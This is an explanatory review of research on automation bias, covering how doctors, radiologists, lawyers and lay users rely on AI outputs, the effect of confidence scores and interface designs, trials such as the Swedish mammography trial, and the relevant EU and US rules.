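If the person and the model made mistakes independently, someone who always knew which to believe would score 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds. The participants achieved most of the possible gain on the birds and none on the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the model. This explanation is consistent with the scores.

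It is optimistic to assume that people and models make independent errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) proves that accuracy alone does not guarantee a gain from combining their judgments, because the gain also depends on how their errors are correlated. On several real forecasting benchmarks, current models did not meet the conditions required for a gain, and prompting them to make different errors from people had limited success.

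The pattern has persisted since the change to generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse a newer set of studies, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with a model again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person alone and the model alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 results included the model working alone. Pairs did relatively well when the person and the model handled different parts of a task. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, and results varied so much between experiments that the average is a weak guide to any one workplace. Still, both analyses give reason to doubt that human review adds safety when the model is more accurate than the reviewer and the reviewer has no good way to check its outputs.

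### Making people think first

The simplest remedy is a general warning, but it does little. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which warning medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. A stronger remedy, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, is to interrupt the quick decision.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested whether people over-rely less on an AI's advice when they don't see it immediately. The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI recommended replacements and explained them. One group saw the advice only if they clicked a button, another had to choose before seeing it and could then revise their choice, and a third had to wait 30 seconds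 for it. Taken together, these groups over-relied less than people who saw the advice and explanation immediately, but they still followed some wrong advice when they would have chosen better alone.

Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so users might switch them off if they could. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. The delay applies to every output, right or wrong, so a 30-second wait adds 50 minutes per 100 outputs. In another meal-planning experiment, which Samu and colleagues review, questions and feedback meant to make people reflect often reduced their performance, apparently because of the extra effort.

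A drop in over-reliance can also be misleading, because people who reject more outputs, right or wrong, will accept fewer wrong ones. In the arrest predictions that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, deciding before seeing the model's prediction did not seem to help people choose when to follow it.

### Adapting the help to the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason tried to help people only when their trust in an AI assistant was very low or very high. Each lay person answered 30 science questions, and each doctor made 30 diagnoses. For each problem, they gave their own answer, saw the assistant's answer and confidence, made a final choice, learned the right answer and rated their trust in the assistant. After a rating of 4 or lower, the assistant's next answer came with an explanation supporting it, and after a rating above 8, it came with reasons it might be wrong. Each experimental group had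 30 lay people or 20 doctors.

When trust was low, the method's supporting explanations reduced inappropriate reliance by 9% to 38%. When trust was high, its counter-explanations improved accuracy by 8% to 20%. Both ranges count only problems on which the person and the assistant initially disagreed and trust was at the relevant extreme.

In a test with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, adapting the help when people's trust was very low or very high raised their accuracy from 58.4% to 67.8% on cases where they disagreed with the model. With the adapted help, people with low trust rejected 44.4% of the model's right answers, down from 65.1%, and people with high trust accepted 42.4% of its wrong answers, down from 56.4%.

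The timing of an intervention seems to matter as much as its content. The doctors became less accurate when supporting explanations appeared on every problem. A ten-second pause when trust was high reduced over-reliance without any explanation, but a message that the AI was "thinking" did not help when trust was low.

The main practical difficulty is knowing how much the user trusts the system. In the experiments, participants reported their trust after every problem, which few people would do at work. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from earlier interactions, but their best estimate correlated at only 0.51 with people's own ratings, and no method reliably detected very high or very low trust. Participants also learned the right answer after each problem, whereas a doctor may not learn it for months, if ever. High trust may also be justified. If a model is much more accurate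 than its user, arguing against its answers could lead the user to reject correct ones. Srinivasan and Thomason also warn that a company could use knowledge of users' trust to manipulate them.

### Laboratory tasks and real losses

In their review *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?* (CHI 2026), Raees, Khan and colleagues object that research on reliance largely overlooks realistic decisions. The small sums at stake in these experiments support this objection. Srinivasan and Thomason paid a bonus of 10 cents per right decision, even to doctors. In the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people's own forecasts would have earned them only 40 cents less than the model's over ten forecasts. When so little is at stake, accepting an output without much thought can be sensible, because checking it may take more time than the possible loss is worth, but it would be reckless if a wrong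 output could injure a patient.

The studies' participants and settings also differ from those of working life. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people recruited through online work platforms tended to gain less from AI than other participants. Most of the interface design studies that Samu and colleagues reviewed lasted a single session. However, their review also describes long-term research in logistics, where frequent updates and inconsistent behaviour weakened planners' trust even when performance stayed acceptable. Nearly all the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed measured reliance, but few directly recorded whether people doubted an answer or tried to verify it.

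Irlenbusch argues that laboratory studies are good at isolating what causes a change in behaviour, while field studies show behaviour in natural settings, but their results may depend on the particular organisation. The evidence that prior errors, agreement and confidence affect reliance is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular rate of over-reliance.

Those rates are hard to adjust for real life because they may be biased in opposite directions. People with more to lose would probably check more, as the effect of payment and feedback in the puzzle study suggests. But the chatbot in that study was wrong about half the time, and Srinivasan and Thomason's simulated assistants were wrong on about a third of problems. A professional whose model is wrong once in a hundred cases has far fewer chances to learn caution and may be less prepared for an error.

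## What happens when doctors and lawyers rely on a model?

Doctors and lawyers sometimes rely on a model's wrong output, even though they know their subjects and answer for their mistakes. Experience seems to help, but even very experienced doctors follow wrong advice. Lawyers have cited court decisions that don't exist, although they could have found this out with a few minutes of searching.

### Wrong advice on scans and X-rays

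Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each mammogram and presented it as the output of a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

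| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Nobody rated these mammograms without a suggestion, so part of each gap comes from correct suggestions helping readers. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, adds that systems in clinical use make far fewer than 12 errors in 40, and that no patient depended on the answers.

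*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* reports a smaller experiment that compared readings with and without AI marks. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. Of the scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as normal without the marks and 23.3% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as normal in both cases. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

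People reading scans can also miss a cancer because the AI didn't mark it. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

One proposed remedy is to show doctors what a model's output is based on. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed the causes of sudden breathing failure from written cases with chest X-rays. Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if an image also highlighted the areas that most influenced the model.

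Other predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. These lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without the highlighted image and by 9.1 points with it, a difference that could be due to chance. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the images showed the models responding to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. That was enough evidence to reject the output, but most of the clinicians apparently did not recognise it as such.

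### Advice from language models

Training in AI doesn't reliably protect doctors from a model's errors either. NEJM Clinician describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in its advice on three of the cases. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted it. The group with the planted errors averaged about 73% and the other group about 85%, according to the trial's 2025 preprint. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

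A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a more specific aid. Seventy-two trained physicians judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the verdicts of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark accuracy from that of the ratings and traffic lights, but only the ratings and traffic lights could help a physician identify which of the six answers to doubt.

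*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes CORA, a language model system that searches clinical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after reading CORA's answer. They also judged whether each cited source supported that answer. Their accuracy on the questions rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% with CORA.

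Whether physicians changed their answers depended heavily on whether the sources seemed to support CORA. When the physician had been wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched in 76.9% of cases if at least one source seemed to support CORA, and in 34.0% if none did. When the physician had been right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in only 34.8% of cases with apparent support, compared with 92.0% without it. The 34.8% figure comes from 23 decisions, in 15 of which a physician gave up a correct answer.

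Chanda and colleagues rightly treat this as a safety risk, but the physicians' strategy was reasonable. In cases where exactly one of the two was right and a source seemed to support CORA, CORA was right 121 times and the physician 23 times, so a physician who always switched would have been right 84% of the time. Even when no source seemed to support it, CORA was right in 50 of 75 such cases, and there the physicians mostly kept their own wrong answers. The study's counts imply that CORA alone was right on about 87.5% of the questions, so the physicians would have done better by accepting every answer. That would be bad advice in general, because CORA running on Llama 4, the same family of models, was right on only 62.2% of open-ended questions drawn from recent case reports.

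In other trials too, doctors with a language model have done no better than the model alone. Sánchez reports one in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4, 74% for those without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a more recent trial in which AI advice improved doctors' diagnoses whether they saw it before or after forming their own opinion, but neither arrangement was clearly better than the AI alone. This fits what Vaccaro and colleagues found for tasks at which the model is better than the person.

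Experiments with planted errors show how doctors respond when a model is wrong, but not how much harm results when errors are as rare as a good model's. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial with a model's real errors. In 5,264 readings of tissue samples, the model was wrong 120 times, and in 93 of those the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction. Only 12 of the 93 were changes from a right diagnosis to a wrong one, because in the other 81 the pathologist's diagnosis without AI had already been wrong. With the model's help, pathologists corrected 477 wrong diagnoses.

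However, the pathologists were not especially resistant to wrong advice. They were initially right in at most 39 of the 120 cases, so they gave up at least three in ten of their correct diagnoses. CORA's physicians did so in 17 of 48 cases, or 35%. The total harm in the pathology trial was small mainly because the model was seldom wrong.

### Combining a probability with one's own reading

A doctor who sees a model's probability has to decide how much it adds to what the image already shows. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how well 227 radiologists do this with chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They varied whether radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and whether radiologists saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so they used the average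 judgement of five chest specialists as the right answer. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' own estimates 18.3% closer to the AI's. Their accuracy did not improve on average, whereas the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The AI's output made them more accurate when it gave a probability near zero and less accurate when it gave one in the middle of the range. It also improved the accuracy of radiologists who were unsure and reduced that of radiologists who were already confident that the patient did not have the condition. A cash bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

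To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation for how a radiologist revises an estimate:

log(odds after seeing the AI) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds before).

The odds are the chance that the patient has the condition divided by the chance that the patient does not. The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's output would be if the patient had the condition than if the patient did not. A radiologist who combines the two correctly has b and d equal to 1, and counts only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own reading. In the best-fitting version, radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, with b below 1, and treated it as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

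Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 20% chance that the patient has it, while the AI's estimate is 40%. Going from 10% to 40% multiplies the odds by six, so a radiologist who treats the AI's output as independent evidence will go from 20% to 60%. But the AI may have responded to the same shadow. If, among patients with the shadow, the AI's output is only 1.5 times as likely in those who have the condition as in those who don't, the right estimate is 27%. A radiologist who gives the AI half weight, with b at 0.5, gets 38%, which is still too high.

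Double counting can even push the estimate in the wrong direction. A radiologist who was 70% sure and learns that the AI says 40% should probably become less sure. But if the radiologist treats the 40% as a rise from the one-in-ten starting point, the estimate would go up to 93%.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that a radiologist whose only fault is giving the AI too little weight can't be worse off for seeing its output, because every change of mind is in the right direction. Double counting explains how seeing the output can do harm. They conclude that unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist who sees the AI's output.

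### The Swedish screening trial

Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, which included over 100,000 women, had a much better result. This was partly because the procedure set out in advance how the AI's output would be used. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, and the trial followed this practice in the control group. In the other group, a program first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

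*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the other rules. The radiologists always saw the score. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists had to read the image without the marks first. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk for further tests unless the finding was obviously false. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. An interim analysis found that the cancers were spread very unevenly.

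| Risk score | Radiologists per examination | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) give the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. In both groups, 98.5% of the women without cancer received a correct all-clear. Interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, occurred in 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of more than 20%, the limit set beforehand. Radiologists also had about 44% fewer readings with AI.

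Lång and colleagues knew that a score would influence radiologists and designed the procedure "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected a low score to make radiologists less likely to raise a false alarm and a high score to make them look harder. Dratsch and colleagues exploited much the same tendency with the wrong suggestions in their experiment. In Sweden the scores were informative, and no woman was recalled or cleared on a score alone. Even in the group with the highest scores, radiologists recalled only 189 of 490 women, and 136 of those recalled had cancer.

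The procedure also assigned the second radiologist to the examinations where a second reading was most likely to matter. It works like the two-threshold policy for checking outputs, except that every examination gets at least one human reading.

The trial compared two complete procedures, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the scores, the marks or the radiologists' closer attention. It also did not measure how often radiologists accepted a wrong score. If many cancers with low scores had been missed, interval cancers should have risen, and they did not. But the trial used one program at one reading centre with 16 mostly experienced radiologists, and it did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

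Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may come to over-rely on AI once it has a good record. Sánchez describes some evidence of a related problem in colonoscopy, from a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI to detect precancerous growths. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. The study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients could also explain the drop.

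Another procedure keeps the AI from influencing the radiologists' readings. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score sent the case to a joint meeting even if neither had found anything. Three readings found more cancers than the usual two, but this procedure does not save radiologists' time.

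### Invented cases in court

Checking a legal citation should be much easier than checking a diagnosis. A citation gives the court, the volume and the page, so anyone with access to a legal database can find out within minutes whether the decision exists.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a lawyer for a passenger suing an airline filed a brief that cited nonexistent court decisions ChatGPT had generated. The airline's lawyers could not find them. The passenger's lawyer had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and got the answer that they were. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

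Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions about such material. It held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, some 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026, it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. It grew by about five entries a day between those dates. The entries include filings by people without a lawyer. The count can't be used to calculate an error rate, because it leaves out inventions that no court noticed, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers have prepared correctly with AI.

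Many people skip checking a model's citations, probably because they greatly underestimate the chance that one is invented. Checking takes too little time to explain why so many skip it. Looking up 30 citations at three minutes each takes an hour and a half. If an invented case would lose the lawyer the equivalent of 100 hours in fines, repairs and lost reputation, checking is worthwhile once the chance of an invention exceeds 1.5%. The lawyer in *Mata* told the judge that he had not known ChatGPT could make up cases and had thought it was a kind of search engine.

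A model's errors can go unnoticed when work passes between people who each assume that someone else has checked it. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer in California used AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to colleagues at another firm, who put its citations into the brief without looking them up. The retired judge overseeing the dispute wrote that he had found the cited decisions persuasive until he searched for them and learned that some did not exist. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

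Other courts have gone beyond fines. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama found that fines and embarrassment were not deterring false citations, so the judge removed three lawyers from the case and referred them to the state bar. The opposing side usually has a strong motive to look for false citations. This safeguard, which medicine lacks, can fail. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia trial judge signed an order that relied on invented cases, and an appeal court later set it aside.

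Specialised legal research tools, which search real databases before answering, reduce the problem but do not remove it. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that put these tools' rate of false answers at 17% to 33%. That rate includes answers that cite a real decision for a claim it does not support. Checking that the decision exists won't catch this kind of error, so the lawyer has to read it, much as CORA's physicians had to judge whether a source supported an answer.

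### What the rules require

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts software that advises clinicians from Food and Drug Administration regulation as a medical device only if they can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. The software must also not analyse medical images, so a program that reads mammograms is a device even if clinicians can review the basis for its results.

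The agency interprets this test in guidance it revised in January 2026. It recommends that developers tell clinicians in plain language what the software is for, what information it uses and how it reaches its recommendations. The revision is more lenient than the 2022 version in some respects. For instance, the agency now generally tolerates software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. In the 2022 version, the agency had warned that people over-rely on software more when a decision is urgent, because they have too little time to consider other information.

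The American test is whether a clinician could review the basis of a recommendation, but a clinician who can do this may still be unable to tell when the recommendation is wrong. Clinicians in Jabbour's experiment could see which parts of the X-ray had influenced a biased model, but the images barely helped them. A developer could meet the test more convincingly by measuring how often clinicians reject wrong recommendations after reviewing their basis.

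Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 requires a second human check only when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. With some exceptions, two people must then confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

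These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the system, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that other European safety laws already cover, including most diagnostic software covered by the Act.

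Knowing about automation bias may not help much by itself. The physicians with 20 hours of AI training presumably knew that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but the errors planted in its output still misled them. Article 26 may be more useful because it mentions support, but it does not specify how many minutes a radiologist should have for each image.

Lawyers have a more direct duty. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims. The rule predates ChatGPT, and courts have readily applied it to invented cases. The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that the amount of checking should depend on the tool and the task. Some courts now state the duty explicitly. The UNC Law Library notes that Florida has changed its rules so that filings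 must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited".

### A duty to check without the time or the means

A duty might improve checking by making people feel responsible. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggested that users who feel accountable for their decisions are less prone to automation bias. But they still need time to check and a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Agarwal and colleagues offered radiologists a bonus for accuracy, which gave them only a motive, and it had no clear effect.

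People often use AI to save time, so they have little time to check its output. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads about 50 screening examinations an hour, or one every 72 seconds. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* describes a pilot in which AI drafted summaries of patients' hospital stays for 100 admissions. Junior doctors changed less of the AI drafts than of summaries written by physicians, but the senior doctors who reviewed the summaries found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. When hospitals count the shorter editing time as a benefit, some of the time saved may come from checks that the junior doctors skipped.

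How a doctor can check a model's output depends heavily on the kind of output. Sánchez suggests that AI has helped in mammography and colonoscopy partly because a doctor can check a spot the AI has marked by looking at it. To check a diagnosis from a language model, the doctor has to redo much of the reasoning. If this explanation is right, a doctor with a duty to check the model's diagnosis effectively has to make the diagnosis themselves, so using the model saves little time.

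Even a careful user cannot detect some failures alone. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program from the company Epic that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and so cannot judge a program's accuracy across a population. Only the hospital or the developer could have measured that accuracy, so it makes little sense to hold individual doctors responsible for checking it.

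When doctors lack the means to check a model's output, a duty to check it mainly determines who is blamed for errors. Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. The body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Instead of making doctors check each output, rules could require hospitals to test the whole procedure, as the Swedish trial did, including who sees the output, when they see it, and which cases get a second reader.

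The duty makes more sense for legal citations, because any lawyer with a database can check whether a decision exists. A program can do this too, and Charlotin has built an automated reference checker called PelAIkan. If courts ran such a program on every filing, they would not have to rely on each lawyer's diligence to catch invented cases. Someone would still have to read the real cases to see whether they support the argument.

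## Does it help to show how confident the model is?

Developers attach confidence scores to outputs so that users who don't have time to check every output can check only the doubtful ones. But even if the score is reliably lower for wrong outputs, it improves a decision only if the user has a better option than the output when the score is low.

### Where the number comes from

A program that sorts images into classes computes a number between 0 and 1 for each class, and the numbers add up to 1. Its confidence is the largest number. A language model computes a probability for each piece of text that could come next. If a question has four options, A to D, a developer can read the probabilities of the four letters and rescale them to add up to 1. For an open question, the developer can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of "true".

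Someone who can't see these probabilities can ask the same question several times. If eight of ten replies give Ulm as Einstein's birthplace, the model's confidence in Ulm is 80%. The replies may differ in wording, so a program has to group those with the same meaning. This method doesn't catch every error, because a model that has learned something false may give it in all ten replies.

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model how sure it is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues note that this can give calibrated scores on short questions, and that asking the model to reason step by step helps. But they cite a comparison in which asking the model was less accurate than reading its internal probabilities.

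### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, a developer groups answers by stated confidence and compares each group's confidence with its hit rate, the share of answers that were right. Here is an invented example with 100 answers.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Hit rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 10 points |
| 80% | 30 | 24 | 80% | 0 points |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

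The usual summary, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Here it is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 15 = 9.5 percentage points. The developer could reduce it to zero by relabelling the answers marked 50% as 60% and those marked 95% as 80%. But the AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, would stay at 0.59, where 0.5 is chance, because the right and wrong answers in each group would still share the same label.

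Expected calibration error can also miss problems. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, which may answer "7" more than 60% of the time when someone asks for a random number from 1 to 10. No single reply is wrong, so a hit rate can't reveal the skew toward 7. The paper's main concern is agents, which must repeatedly decide whether to act, gather more evidence or ask for help.

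In the samples Steyvers and colleagues tested, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were overconfident on multiple-choice questions, while GPT-4o mini was somewhat underconfident on trivia. The models' AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.78. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* accepts that language models can estimate their average error rate well, but finds that AUROC is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. These studies were published in 2024 and 2025, so today's best models may have a higher AUROC. Higher accuracy alone would not show that they do, since a model can make fewer errors without getting better at flagging the ones that remain.

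### When people see a score

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age and occupation. After 20 practice cases, each worker made 40 predictions, choosing after each one between their own answer and a model's. Half the workers saw a well-calibrated confidence score, which showed how many times out of ten the model would be right about similar people.

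Workers who did not see the model's confidence score relied on the model about equally often at every confidence level. Those who saw the score relied on the model more often when its confidence was above 80%, even in versions of the task that hid the model's answer, but their final answers were no more accurate.

The workers were less accurate than the model at every confidence level. Overall, they were right 65% of the time on their own, and the model was right 75% of the time. A low score made them less likely to use answers that were still better, on average, than their own. When the score was high, they mostly agreed with the model anyway. With 36 workers in each group, the experiment could have missed a small gain, but workers in a larger group would still have been less accurate than the model.

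### When people have only the model's words

Chatbots usually show no confidence score, so users judge an answer by how it reads. Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 people to read a language model's explanations and estimate the chance that each answer was right. With ordinary explanations, people's estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, barely better than guessing (0.5) and well below that of the models' own confidence scores.

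The researchers then had the models begin their answers with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanations. People were much less confident in answers with unsure wording. They were more confident in answers with longer explanations, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 when people saw only the answer and the model's stated confidence.

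The models used each wording regardless of their actual confidence. To estimate the effect of accurate wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. For these responses, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But no participant used a model whose wording was reliable throughout, so the result doesn't show whether people would learn to depend on such wording or start to ignore it.

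Participants also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and these were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence. Most participants didn't know enough to do better. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A warning that the model was unsure would have been more useful to someone who could look up the answer.

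### When the score is misleading

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested what happens when an AI's stated confidence is wrong. They had 184 people answer 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, saw advice from a simulated AI labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The advice was right on ten puzzles. The label was helpful on eight puzzles, with high confidence in right advice or low confidence in wrong advice. It was misleading on seven, with high confidence in wrong advice or low confidence in right advice, and medium on the other five.

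Advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when its confidence labels were helpful and by 2 points when they were reversed. People gave up right answers for wrong advice more readily when the label was high. The researchers' index of this tendency was 0.46 for high-confidence labels and 0.14 for low ones. The opposite error, keeping a wrong answer despite right advice, scored 5.96 when the label was low and 0.53 when it was high.

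A label of high or low confidence was helpful in only 8 of 15 cases, little better than chance, but people followed it anyway. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants partly sensed which labels were unreliable, because they rated advice with helpful labels as more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). That difference is small, and people may have just found that advice more convincing. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles could explain part of the result.

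A real confidence score would probably achieve less than the 20-point gain. Fregosi and colleagues call advice "calibrated" if the label is high when the advice is right and low when it is wrong, so the label always shows whether the advice is right. A model that is calibrated in the usual sense is wrong on one in ten of the answers it marks 90%, and people would probably accept most of those wrong answers.

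Inaccurate confidence scores can help. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which exaggerating a model's confidence sometimes made people more accurate, apparently because they have trouble interpreting probabilities.

### Why a perfectly calibrated score may not be enough

Calibration holds on average over all cases with the same score, but a user often knows something that makes her case different from the others. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, study a user who combines the model's confidence with her own. They assume that a rational user never becomes less willing to act when either confidence rises. They prove that in some situations every such policy is worse than the best possible policy, even though the model is perfectly calibrated and the outcome is more likely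 when the user is more confident.

A card game that they later used in an experiment shows how this can happen. A player sees 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guesses whether a card drawn at random from the pile is red or black. Suppose the model gives red a 54% chance, and that half of the piles with this score have 31 red cards and half have 39. The average is 35 out of 65, or 54%, so the model is calibrated. Suppose also that the game shows mostly red cards from the piles with 31 and mostly black cards from the piles with 39. A player who sees mostly red will naturally guess red, although black is more likely. The best policy is to guess the color that appears less often among the cards shown, which few players would think of.

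Something similar could happen in a clinic if old scars made doctors more suspicious of a disease but also explained some of the shadows that raised the model's score.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose a condition that rules this out, which they call human-alignment. Write a for the model's confidence that an outcome Y will occur and h for the user's. Then for any two groups of cases,

if a ≤ a′ and h ≤ h′, then P( Y occurs, given a and h ) ≤ P( Y occurs, given a′ and h′ ).

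The condition requires that if both the model and the user are at least as confident in one group as in another, the outcome is at least as likely in the first group. When this holds exactly, a rational user can reach the best possible policy. When it fails by at most a small amount α, the loss is at most a fixed multiple of α. If a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the multiple is 2.5.

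A developer can meet the condition by calibrating the model separately for each level of the user's own confidence. This requires records of how sure users were before they saw the score and of what turned out to be true. If the calibration is exact, the new score already takes the user's confidence into account, so the user should follow it as it is. Adjusting it for that confidence again would count the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did with AI probabilities.

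Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea with 703 players of the card game. Three groups of about 100 had the same perfectly calibrated model, but the visible cards were selected differently for each group. Among players who first made the worse guess, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to the better guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group.

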